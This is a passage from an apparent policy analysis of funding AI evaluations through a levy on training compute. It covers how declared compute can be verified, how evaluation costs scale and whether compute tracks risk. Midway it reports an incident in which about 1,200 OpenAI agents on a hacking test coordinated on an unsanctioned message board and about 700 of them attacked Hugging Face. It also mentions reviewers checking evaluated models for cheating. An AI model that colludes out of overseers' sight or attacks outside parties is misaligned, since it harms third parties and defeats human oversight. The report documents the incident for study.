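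The missing items are ordinary facts about a training job, and a company's engineers need most of them for their own work. The way work is classified would have to change more. Dean and Larsen's auditor checks whether work classed as harmless is in fact harmless, while a levy auditor would check whether the experiments, tests and abandoned runs that a company left out of its total contributed nothing to a finished model. Random sampling in proportion to compute would suit that task well. The auditor could pick 30 excluded jobs this way and trace what happened to their outputs.

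Log audits expose more confidential information than declarations do, because the auditor sees project names, code and data. The levy authority would need only the totals and the auditor's opinion, so the detailed records could stay on the company's premises.

### Cloud bills, chip purchases and electricity

Records held by other companies are harder for a developer to alter than its own. A cloud provider knows how many chips a customer rented, for how long and how they were connected, because it needs this information for billing. Renting tens of thousands of chips on a fast network for several months suggests a large training run. Erben and colleagues think cloud providers could supply this data without much technical difficulty.

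These records give only an upper limit on a developer's compute, so they can expose an overstated figure, but developers paying a levy will want to understate theirs. A bill for 70 million H100-hours means that the customer performed at most about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, if utilisation was no higher than 60%. A declaration of 5 × 10^25 FLOP would be consistent with the same bill, since the chips would have performed that much at 20% utilisation. The customer may also have spent some of the hours on experiments.

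Many large developers own their chips or have close ties to a cloud company, so the cloud record is hardly independent. A regulator in Europe also faces a legal obstacle, because about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, according to Erben and colleagues. They suggest that a developer could voluntarily ask its cloud provider to confirm its figures. The United Nations brief on verification describes a stricter arrangement in which developers notify a government before a large run, and cloud providers check the notification before they grant access to the chips. A levy could use something similar, much as tax authorities receive wage figures from both employers and workers.

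Purchase records are useful to an auditor who can see invoices and installation dates, but much less useful to outsiders. In August 2026 the Guardian reported from internal documents that Microsoft had 2.2 million AI chips in operation. According to ServerNews' *Баланс не сходится* (2026), that was half the number experts had forecast. International Business Times' *Microsoft Is Significantly Behind Its Own Targets For AI Chip Deployment* (2026) adds that, according to Microsoft sources, the total had barely changed in a year despite billions spent on data centres. If experts can be wrong by a factor of two about how many chips a company has, they can't tell from its spending how it used them.

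Erben and colleagues suggest using electricity consumption as another check, to infer how many hours the hardware ran. If an H100 and its share of the server and cooling draw 1.4 kilowatts, 70 million chip-hours use about 98 gigawatt-hours. A developer that declared only 35 million chip-hours for a building devoted to that run would have to account for the other 49 gigawatt-hours. But a meter reading combines the electricity used for training with any used to serve customers in the same building, and it doesn't measure how many useful operations the chips performed each hour.

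Meter readings and cloud bills reveal little about a model's design, so sharing them compromises confidentiality less than sharing logs, though they show how much a company spends and where. Companies already keep these records, but no authority appears to collect them to check declared training compute.

### Verification at the hardware

Devices attached to the chips, or built into them, could in principle check a declaration without anyone reading the company's files. The United Nations brief describes power meters and network monitors that detect tampering and authenticate their own readings. Data centres could add these to existing equipment, but the readings can't show what the chips are computing. Future chips might be able to prove almost any fact about a computation while keeping the model secret. The most optimistic experts thought hardware able to satisfy rival states could reach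 production at scale in two years for tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic thought it impossible.

Erben and colleagues discuss an older proposal that combines activity logs on the chip, regular inspections by regulators and tracking of chips through the supply chain. They think it could be very effective against both false declarations and undeclared runs, but the technology didn't exist in 2025. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), a survey by David (in Somerville), who disclaims expertise in the field, reports that the technology still isn't ready to deploy.

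Location tracking is further along. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) describes Nvidia software that tracks the location of the company's chips to counter smuggling. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, puts the software's accuracy at about 20 miles at best, and Nvidia hasn't said when verification will start. A levy authority would gain little from it, because a chip's location doesn't show how many operations the chip performed.

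Confidential computing, which the newest chips already support, may be more useful. It lets two parties run a program that both have inspected on data that each keeps secret from the other. The United Nations brief gives the example of an evaluator testing a model without seeing its weights. The same feature might let an auditor's program add up a developer's token counts and release only the total. The auditor would still have to establish that the logs were genuine.

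Most of this research is meant for treaties between rival states, where cheating might bring a military advantage. Special hardware that costs tens of millions of dollars to develop would be hard to justify for an $11 million fund, but a levy could use it if governments built it for other reasons.

### Finding runs that nobody declared

Erben and colleagues stress that checking a declared figure and finding an undeclared run are separate problems. Checking a figure requires a close look at records the authority knows about, while finding an undeclared run requires a list of everybody who could have done the training. Lifland (2026) makes a similar distinction in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, where auditors must confirm both that the computing power they can see went where the company claims and that there is none they can't see.

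Erben and colleagues suggest requiring cloud providers to identify their largest customers, as banks must, and keeping a map of large chip clusters. The United States briefly had rules of both kinds. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report clusters capable of more than 10^20 FLOP per second, or about 100,000 H100s at peak speed. At 40% utilisation, such a cluster would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days. Regulators could also use satellite images and energy data to look for unreported clusters, though Erben and colleagues would use such monitoring only as a last resort, against companies suspected of persistent fraud.

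Test scores far above normal for a model's declared compute would be another reason to question the declared figure, though efficient training could also explain them.

Some of these gaps may never close. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft on verifying AI agreements between rival countries, does not cover secret data centres, and its author thinks the solutions to those are more political than technical. Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, are more hopeful about detecting developers that split or alter their workloads to avoid regulation, and propose a way to do so using cloud providers' data.

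A company might leave a training run at a known data centre out of its declaration, particularly if the model was only for internal use. Secret data centres are a minor worry for a levy, because nobody would hide one to avoid a charge of less than 0.4% of the cost of the compute.

The auditor can look for such gaps by comparing the log with the company's stock of chips. If the company with a million H100s accounts for only 324 million of its 336 million chip-hours, even after counting idle time, the missing 12 million would be enough for a run of 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. The comparison depends on a reliable list of chips, so invoices and cloud contracts are more useful here than in checking the size of any one run.

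### The comparison with financial audits

Checking declared compute is arguably no harder than auditing a company's accounts. Financial auditors also work with estimates, such as the value of unsold stock or the remaining life of a machine, and check samples instead of every transaction. With only a few payers, each completing a limited number of large runs a year, an authority could examine every run. A false declaration would save very little compared with the cost of the training, and an executive who signed it would risk a large fine and a scandal. Governments already rely on private companies for similar checks. The United Nations brief gives the examples of airlines verifying passenger lists and banks verifying customers' identities.

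The opposing argument is that declared compute is harder to audit than financial accounts. A sale appears in the records of both the buyer and the seller, and an auditor can ask a bank to confirm a balance. When a company trains a model on its own chips in its own building, its own software writes the log and nobody outside has a matching record. Accountants also have long-established rules for making estimates, but no standard method exists for counting operations across different models. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* warns that such ambiguities create loopholes. Auditors would also need to understand large training clusters, and AI companies pay far more for that skill than audit firms do.

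A closer comparison might be with tax credits for research. A tax inspector can usually confirm that a company paid its engineers, but may argue with it for years about whether their work qualified as research. A levy auditor could likewise confirm that a run took place and how many tokens it processed, but would find it harder to settle whether the run was an experiment, a failure or part of the finished model. Better meters wouldn't resolve those disputes, but a law with few exclusions would leave less to dispute.

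## Whether training compute tracks the cost of evaluating a model

Training compute is a poor guide to what it costs to evaluate a model. Evaluators spend most of their money on staff and on building tests, and neither depends much on the model's training compute. Larger models do cost more to run during the tests. But even on favourable assumptions, a model trained with a hundred times as much compute costs only about ten times as much per token to run, while a levy at a flat rate on compute would charge its developer a hundred times as much.

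### The work in one evaluation

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, that the model completes half the time. Staff first set up access to the model. If it is unreleased, they have to restrict who can see it and debug an unfamiliar interface. If it is open, they have to find a hosting company that runs it correctly and keeps no data. They then try the model on a small set of practice tasks and choose a scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and lets it take many steps on its own.

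Next, the model attempts each task in the main set six times, for a total of about 1,000 runs. In theory these take a day, but the software often breaks and some tasks need repairs. Reviewers then look for runs in which the model cheated and check whether it had enough tokens to finish. The whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

No step in this procedure gets longer just because a developer used more training compute. On a single day in August 2025, METR added results for GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and gpt-oss-120b, a small open model from OpenAI.

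A full evaluation for dangerous capabilities covers more ground than METR's time horizon, but it has the same kinds of cost.

| Part of the workload | What drives the cost | Does it rise with training compute? |
|---|---|---|
| Building and maintaining tests | Abilities that existing tests can't measure | Only when a model is the first to outgrow the tests |
| Expert time | The number of risk areas and how closely experts examine each | Perhaps in steps |
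| Running the model | The number of tokens and the price of each | Yes, but more slowly than compute |
| Drawing out the model's full abilities | How unfamiliar the model is and how many set-ups staff try | Weakly |
| Repetition | The number of releases | No |

### Staff and test-building

In May 2026 the American think tank IFP estimated that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testing body, would need up to $84 million a year to do everything assigned to it in the administration's AI Action Plan. That includes $24.6 million for staff to develop evaluations and standards, and $13.7 million for staff to monitor the field and run evaluations. At IFP's figure of about $350,000 a year for each technical post, those sums would pay for about 70 and 39 people respectively. IFP budgets for computing at 8% of the cost of staff and overheads, which is less than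 $6 million, or about 7% of the total.

IFP expects most of the work of building tests to come early, because it thinks tests can run for many years before they need major updates. METR's experience suggests that they need updating sooner. METR introduced its time horizon measure in March 2025 and later enlarged the set of tasks, but by 8 May 2026 it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Tests of hacking skills are also becoming less useful as models improve. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models completed just over 10% of apprentice-level tasks in early 2024 and about half of them by the time of publication.

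Harder tests are expensive to make. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), Rein, a METR researcher, said that creating the tasks was the most expensive and difficult part of the work. METR also pays skilled people to attempt each task to measure how long it takes. Rein estimated that these attempts cost somewhere between tens of thousands and the low hundreds of thousands of dollars for the main set. For longer tasks, METR has to find people with rarer skills, pay them for more hours and accept that more of them will fail.

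Evaluation costs rise with capability, and therefore loosely with training compute. But the cost of writing harder tests arises once, when a model first outgrows the existing ones. If one developer's model forces METR to write week-long tasks, METR can reuse them for the next ten models. A levy per FLOP would spread the cost over all these models, which might be fair, but the charge for each model wouldn't reflect what it had cost to evaluate.

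Expert time depends mostly on how many kinds of danger the evaluator looks for. Biology and chemistry tests need specialists, some of whom IFP expects CAISI to borrow from other agencies. Somebody also has to read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to see whether it failed because the question was flawed. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) points out that two of the risks covered by an OpenAI proposal for federal testing, loss of control and recursive self-improvement (AI speeding up its own development), have no accepted method of measurement. An evaluator has to do the research to develop one before it can test a model of any size for these risks.

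Drawing out a model's full abilities takes experiments with different scaffolds, and *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (below) found that the choice of scaffold can drastically change both accuracy and cost. A new company's first model may need much more of this work than a developer's sixth model in a familiar series, even if it took much less compute to train. A fund's own rules can add to the work. Koivula and Tlaie would rotate assessors who work with a single company, as Britain requires of listed companies' auditors, and each new assessor would have to learn the company's systems.

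### What public evaluators spend

The UK institute, or AISI, had tested more than 30 frontier models by December 2025, according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025). If it had received its current £66 million a year since it began evaluations in November 2023, it would have spent nearly £140 million over that period, or at most £4.6 million per model on average.

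CAISI received $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. IFP also includes a $10 million loan in the budget, which brings the three-year total to $40 million. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, says the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, so they cost at most $1 million each on average.

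The UK and American bodies both test leading companies' newest models, so training compute is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. The UK money also pays for research on safeguards and alignment and for grants to outside researchers, and an American "evaluation" may be a smaller piece of work. An evaluator's budget largely determines how deep its evaluations go.

Governments haven't settled how deep testing should be. A pending House bill would give CAISI $20 million a year, but its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, said at a House science committee hearing in July that the real need would be closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the centre, by then renamed CAISSI, still had $10 million a year and had stopped publishing its research. In Britain, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for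 AI* (2026) announced a further £120 million for AISI. Governments need to decide how much testing to buy before anyone can calculate the costs a levy is meant to recover.

The EU's evaluators have less of a track record, since the Commission gained the power to demand access to models only on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 staff in the evaluation unit. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* gives the Commission's figure of more than 40 in the safety unit, out of more than 140 in the AI Office. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, a report by the group Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

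IFP wants CAISI to assess foreign and open models as well as American ones, but some of this work has no obvious payer. If a foreign developer can't be made to pay the levy, the companies that do pay will cover the cost of testing its models, whatever the levy is based on.

### The price of running the tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, and one pass through a small benchmark costs very little. *CFAgentBench* (2026) gives agents 40 construction-finance tasks, five times each. At list prices, a full pass would cost about $57 for Claude Opus 4.8, and it costs less than $3 for open models. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports several hundred dollars for one pass through SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems, and more than $2,200 for the most expensive model on a version that includes images. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) did not run Claude Opus 4.1 on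 a web-browsing benchmark because the expected cost was about $20,000. That is about 350 times the CFAgentBench figure for Claude Opus 4.8, a model in the same product line, mostly because the benchmarks differ.

An evaluator that tries many scaffolds will pay for many passes, and fifty passes at $2,200 each would cost $110,000. *The Price of Progress* (2025) warns that such costs make benchmarking unaffordable for independent and academic evaluators. It adds that its figures exclude the newer agent benchmarks, which cost even more.

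The cost of an evaluation also depends on how the evaluator pays for access to the model. *FutureSim* (2026), which replays world events to test how agents adapt, ran GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 through subscriptions that cost about $220 a month. The paper suggests that paying by the token might have cost ten times as much for the same experiments.

The highest published cost of a single outside review is for METR's investigation of an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents that were taking a hacking test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another non-profit,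 spent six days at OpenAI's premises over three visits. They had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and used AI agents for much of the reading.

The inquiry used about $400,000 of API credits, which pay for access to a company's models. OpenAI provided the credits free, and METR took no other payment. If the three investigators had worked full-time for the four weeks between the first visit and the report's release, their time would have cost about $80,000 at IFP's rate, or about a fifth as much as the credits. In IFP's budget for CAISI, by contrast, computing costs are a small fraction of staff costs.

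That $400,000 depended on how much the agents had written and on the price of the model that read it, not directly on the training compute of the models that attacked Hugging Face. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) adds that the investigators used a model from the same family as one involved in the attack. An independent fund would have to pay such bills itself, because an evaluator that relies on a developer's free credits depends on that developer for what may be its largest expense.

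METR (2026) also disclosed that thieves had used about $600,000 of its credits over three weeks in March before anybody noticed. METR said its staff were used to evaluations that consume many tokens. The theft is only weak evidence of normal spending, though, because the credits were free, the account had no spending limit and METR's dashboard didn't show all the requests.

### The best case: a square root

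Model size connects training compute to running costs. With N now standing for parameters and D for tokens, the earlier formulas give about 6 × N × D operations for training and 2 × N for each token when the finished model runs. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that developers got the best results from a given amount of training compute by using about 20 tokens per parameter. Putting D = 20N into the training formula gives

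C ≈ 6 × N × 20N = 120 × N²

N ≈ √(C ÷ 120)

The number of parameters therefore grows with the square root of training compute. A training run with a hundred times as much compute produces a model with ten times as many parameters, and processing each token takes ten times as much arithmetic.

METR's 1,000 runs give a rough idea of the dollar amounts. Rein said METR had been allowing about 8 million tokens per run, so a full set could use up to 8 billion tokens. The table assumes the evaluator rents H100 chips at $2 an hour and generates text at 10% utilisation. The last column uses the example rate of half a cent per 10^18 FLOP.

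| Training compute | Parameters | Operations per token | Cost of 8 billion tokens | Flat levy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 91 billion | 1.8 × 10^11 | $8,200 | $5,000 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 910 billion | 1.8 × 10^12 | $82,000 | $500,000 |

Testing the larger model costs about $74,000 more, roughly the cost of one technical employee for eleven weeks, but the levy on it is $495,000 higher. A charge proportional to the square root of compute would fit this part of the cost better than a flat rate per unit of compute.

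Developers no longer follow the 20-token rule closely. A smaller model trained on more text costs less to run, which matters to a company with many customers. Llama 3.1 405B trained on about 39 tokens per parameter, and Model A from the European Commission's guidelines trained on almost 870. The square-root relationship still holds if every developer moves to the same new ratio, because only the constant 120 changes, but it fails when the ratio differs between models. If the larger run in the table had used 80 tokens per parameter and the smaller one 20, the larger model would have had only five times as many parameters as the smaller one.

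### Costs and compute for named models

Checking whether training compute tracks evaluation cost requires both figures for the same model, and these are rarely available together because leading American laboratories keep their training compute secret.

*Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) estimated the cost of three tests on three models at April 2025 prices. The developers of two of the models published enough to estimate their training compute. DeepSeek reported that the base model for R1 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and post-training probably brought the total to about 4 × 10^24. Meta built Llama-3.2-90B on a 70-billion-parameter text model trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which comes to 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP before any training on images.

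| | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama-3.2-90B | GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | About 4 × 10^24 FLOP | About 6 × 10^24 FLOP | Not published |
| Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | $1.09 | $0.57 | $81.27 |
| Hacking tasks (Cybench) | $1.57 | $2.26 | $197.14 |
| Assistant tasks (GAIA level 3) | $9.37 | $15.11 | $1,265.02 |

Llama had about one and a half times as much training compute as R1. It cost more to test on the hacking and assistant tasks, but only about half as much on the science questions, probably because R1 writes out long reasoning before it answers. Two models are too few to establish whether evaluation cost generally rises with training compute.

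GPT-4.5 cost between 75 and 135 times as much as R1. If running costs rose with the square root of training compute, GPT-4.5 would have needed at least 2 × 10^28 FLOP, far more than any company had used by then. If they rose in direct proportion, it would have needed between 3 × 10^26 and 5.5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is possible. The price gap therefore fits a flat rate better, but because GPT-4.5's training compute is unknown, the comparison can't show how much of the gap came from training compute and how much from OpenAI's margin or the cost of hosting an unusually expensive model.

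*EarthVerse* (2026) tested ten models on questions about the Earth and natural hazards, at costs ranging from about $43 for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to $3,272 for Claude Fable 5. Claude Haiku 4.5 cost $966 to test, while DeepSeek V4 Flash cost $44 and scored slightly higher. Haiku used somewhat more tokens, but the main reason for the difference was its price of $5 per million tokens, compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek. Haiku also used almost three times as many tokens per task as Fable 5, Anthropic's most expensive model in the comparison, so testing a cheaper model doesn't always save as much as its price suggests.

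### Model designs that break the link

Two models with the same training compute can cost very different amounts to run, because a mixture-of-experts model uses only its active parameters for each token. The earlier trillion-parameter example has 100 billion active parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. It took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train and needs about 2 × 10^11 operations per token to run. A dense model trained with the same compute under the 20-token rule would have 274 billion parameters and need about 5.5 × 10^11 operations per token. Both developers would owe $45,000, although testing the dense model takes almost three times as much computation per token.

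An evaluator that hosts the mixture-of-experts model, however, has to keep all trillion parameters in memory, which takes more chips than the dense model needs. Which model costs less to evaluate therefore depends partly on whether the evaluator can run enough tests at once to use those chips fully.

If a developer doubles a model's training compute by adding reinforcement learning, the levy doubles, but the number of parameters and the cost of producing each token stay the same. Testing might still become more expensive, because models trained to reason usually write more before they answer.

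### Longer tasks

More capable models can attempt longer tasks, which use many more tokens. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, the philosopher Ord estimated that over seven years the size of leading models grew about 4,000-fold, while the number of tokens they generated per task grew about 100,000-fold. Calculating evaluation costs from model size alone would miss the larger increase.

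Ord also used a METR chart to calculate what agents cost for each hour a human would need to do the same work. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks, or about $10 per task, and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, or about $240 per task. The longer task cost about 25 times as much, although it would take a human less than three times as long and the model's training compute was the same. Ord warns that METR's prices for OpenAI's reasoning models may have been too high, but the ratio wouldn't change if they were all too high by the same factor.

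The rise is steep partly because an agent often rereads everything so far at each step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, an agent that takes ten steps processes 55,000 tokens in total, and one that takes twenty processes 210,000, almost four times as many. In *CFAgentBench*, which works this way, about 97% of the tokens were input. Developers often charge less for text that a model has recently processed, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it.

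Training compute is most likely to track evaluation cost if models trained with more compute are tested on longer tasks. If a hundredfold increase in training compute made each token ten times as expensive, and the longer tests required ten times as many tokens, running costs would rise a hundredfold, as would the levy.

Running the model accounts for only part of an evaluation's cost. In IFP's budget the share is 7%, which would be $70,000 of a $1 million evaluation. If the cost per token grows with the square root of training compute, evaluating a model trained with a hundred times the compute would cost $1.63 million. If the tests also used ten times as many tokens, the total would be $7.93 million. Even then, a hundredfold increase in training compute would raise the cost of the evaluation only about eightfold.

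If tokens came to make up most of the cost of an evaluation, as they did in METR's inquiry, the total would rise more nearly in proportion to training compute. But evaluators choose how much to spend on tokens. METR told Ord that it keeps running a model until performance stops improving, and sometimes well past that point to be sure. It can therefore spend many times what the result required, for reasons unrelated to training.

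### One large model or five updates

Developers that release often create more work than their training compute suggests. Suppose developer A trains one model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Developer B trains a base model with 10^26 FLOP, keeps it unreleased, and releases five successors, each made by adding 10^25 FLOP to the base. Counting each operation once, to avoid charging for the base repeatedly, B has used

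10^26 + 5 × 10^25 = 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

At the example rate, A pays $2.5 million for one evaluation, which is 3.3 times the $750,000 that B pays for five.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Operations charged | 5 × 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^26 |
| Levy | $2.5 million | $750,000 |
| Models to evaluate | 1 | 5 |
| Levy per evaluation | $2.5 million | $150,000 |

If the fund breaks even and all six evaluations cost the same, each costs about $542,000. A pays almost $2 million more than the cost of its own evaluations, and that money covers the shortfall on B's evaluations.

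Assuming that every model costs the same to evaluate overstates the cost of evaluating B's models, because an evaluator can reuse much of its work on closely related models. If each of B's models after the first takes only a fifth as much work, B's five models together need 1.8 times as much work as A's one, but B still pays less than a third as much as A.

METR's recent workload looks more like B's case than A's. Between August 2025 and April 2026, it published time horizons for five models in OpenAI's GPT-5 series: GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4. METR listed the next model, GPT-5.5, among those without a result, and says it skips some releases because of limited capacity. The amount of additional training between the five models isn't public, but each needed its own runs and review.

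Frequent releases also force an evaluator to keep spare staff. Under the OpenAI proposal that Khan examined, a developer could release a model if CAISI missed the deadline for testing it. CAISI would therefore need enough staff for its busiest month, and several medium-sized models arriving at once could require more people than one very large model.

### Do larger models need deeper tests?

A defender of charging by training compute could reply that the number of evaluations is misleading, because A's model is much larger and needs much deeper tests. A's model may be the first to show an early version of a dangerous ability, and experts could spend months working out how serious it is. B's updates might need only a quick check that nothing important has changed.

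Training compute may partly track the cost of evaluating a model. Evaluators can use cheap automated tests to rule out many dangers in a weak model, but a model that does well on those tests needs harder tasks, more specialists and more attempts to draw out what it can do. If compute helps to identify the models that need this extra work, it helps to identify the ones that cost more to evaluate.

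But for the levy to match the work, A's evaluation would have to be deep enough to cost about 17 times as much as each of B's. A's model has only about four and a half times the cumulative training compute of each successor. If running costs rose in proportion to compute and made up 7% of the cost of evaluating one of B's models, they would make A's evaluation only about 25% more expensive. The rest of the difference would have to come from extra expert work.

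Extra expert work is also more likely to depend on what a model can do than on how much compute was used to train it. B might use its last 10^25 FLOP on reinforcement learning that makes the fifth successor much better at hacking. That model would need a thorough evaluation, but the levy on its additional training would be $50,000. Anthropic has said that some of its models that advanced the frontier in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, so the model that takes the most work to evaluate in a given year may not be the one with the most training compute.

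Compute is more useful for deciding which models get a first round of tests. After that round, a model's results are a better guide to how much more work it needs. An evaluator could record its staff hours and token costs for each model from that point to find out whether larger models cost more to evaluate.

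## Whether training compute tracks risk and ability to pay

If training compute is a poor guide to what an evaluation costs, a levy on it needs another justification. The levy might charge developers in proportion to the danger their models create or to what they can afford, or it might aim to discourage very large training runs. Compute can identify models that may be dangerous, but it is too crude to set charges in proportion to the danger. It is only a rough guide to what a developer can afford, and it fails for companies that train efficiently. A levy just large enough to fund evaluation would hardly change how much training anyone does.

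### Compute as a first filter for risk

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, give the fullest defence of compute as a sign of risk. They argue that more training compute lowers a model's loss, that lower loss usually goes with greater capabilities, and that a more capable model can do more harm because people can misuse it for more dangerous purposes and will rely on it more widely. Scaling laws, which are measured relationships between compute and loss, support the first step. The other two steps are less reliable. Larger models have done worse than smaller ones on some tasks, and some abilities seem to appear suddenly. Risk also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself.

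Heim and Koessler still prefer compute to more accurate measures as a starting point, because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test. Compute is also hard to game. A company might lower a model's score on a particular benchmark without making the model much less capable, but with a given set of methods it can't cut compute without weakening the model. Heim and Koessler therefore recommend using compute as an "initial filter" that triggers notification, testing and risk assessment, and then using the test results to decide which safeguards the developer needs.

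Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call training compute "a very imperfect proxy for risk". They consider capability tests a better proxy, and think direct estimates of risk would be ideal if they were reliable. Some industries already base decisions on such estimates. In the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Koessler and colleagues think estimates of risk from AI are still far too unreliable to use this way.

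### From a filter to a price

Some arithmetic shows how quickly a chain of imperfect links loses information. Suppose each of Heim and Koessler's three links had a correlation of 0.8, which would be strong, and compute affected risk only through that chain. The correlation between compute and risk would be

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51,

and compute would account for about a quarter of the variation in risk (0.51² ≈ 0.26). A regulator can live with that in a filter, because tests of the models above the line will show which ones are harmless. A bill has no second stage. The developer of a large model that turns out to be harmless has still paid for a danger it didn't create.

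Even if ranking models by compute also ranked them correctly by risk, setting a price would require knowing how much riskier one model is than another. Nobody knows whether ten times the compute means twice the risk, a hundred times the risk, or ten times, as a flat rate per unit of compute assumes. Insurers also price on crude proxies, such as a driver's age, but they can check them against decades of claims.

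Heim and Koessler argue that the cruder the proxy, the less costly and less definitive the requirement attached to it should be. The example levy can be defended on this basis, because it is so small that even a large error in it does little harm. That is a fair argument for charging large developers something, but it gives no reason to prefer a rate per FLOP to any other small charge.

Critics of compute thresholds have a stronger case against a levy per FLOP than against thresholds themselves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the researcher Hooker's view that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had overlooked the limited role that thresholds are meant to play. That reply does not defend a levy, which gives compute a much larger role.

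### How much compute a capability needs now

Training compute has tracked capability less closely since 2024. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are roughly eight points apart on it. The table lists some of these scores with Epoch's estimates of training compute. The last column shows the charge at the example rate, ignoring thresholds.

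| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score | Levy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 | $105,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 3.5 × 10^24 | 140 | $17,500 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 3.8 × 10^26 | 138 | $1.9 million |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147 | $2.5 million |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 | $330,000 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 | $29,000 |

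DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.5 came out five weeks apart with similar scores, but GPT-4.5 used about 110 times as much compute. Even if the compute estimate for R1 is three times too low and the one for GPT-4.5 is ten times too high, GPT-4.5 still used more than three times as much. The comparison between Grok 4 and Kimi K2.5 is weaker, because Epoch labels its Grok 4 estimate speculative and the ranges for the two models' compute overlap.

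Much of the difference comes from how developers use the compute. DeepSeek made R1 by training its V3 model to reason through problems. V3 scored 133 with 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and the May 2025 version of R1 scored 142 with 4.0 × 10^24, about a fifth more compute.

These models are no longer at the frontier. GPT-6 Astra reached 166 in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, but Epoch has no compute estimate for most of the leading models released this year.

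Better data and methods also reduce the compute needed for a given capability. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho guesses that the requirement falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects several estimates of around threefold or fourfold a year, while MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests the rate might be sixtyfold. Ho explains that the data are thin, the estimates miss much of the progress in post-training, and developers may tune models to do well on benchmarks.

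Suppose a dangerous capability needs 2 × 10^26 FLOP today, for a levy of $1 million. Two years later, developers could reach the same capability with much less:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute after two years | Levy |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 5 × 10^25 | $250,000 |
| Tenfold | 2 × 10^24 | $10,000 |
| Fiftyfold | 8 × 10^22 | $400 |

All three figures are below the American threshold of 10^26, so in practice the developer would pay nothing. The danger might be smaller by then, because society would have had two years to adapt, but no one would expect it to shrink by exactly the same factor as the compute.

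In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Ho argues that compute is still the biggest factor in which companies can compete at the frontier, despite efficiency gains. Distillation might reduce the compute a smaller company needs by a factor of several, but probably not by a factor of ten, and large companies can also copy good ideas from small ones.

Some improvements also help large training runs most. Ho cites experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that compared the transformer with an older design. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. This suggests that developers with the most compute gain the most from such advances, although the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP and applying their results to frontier models requires a long extrapolation.

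Training compute helps predict which developers will reach the frontier in a given year, but is much less useful for predicting how far apart two of their models will be. Even the first prediction does not always hold. In 2026, Interconnects' *Kimi K3* ranked laboratories by their best model and put the Chinese company Moonshot third, behind Anthropic and OpenAI, although Chinese laboratories have far less compute than American ones.

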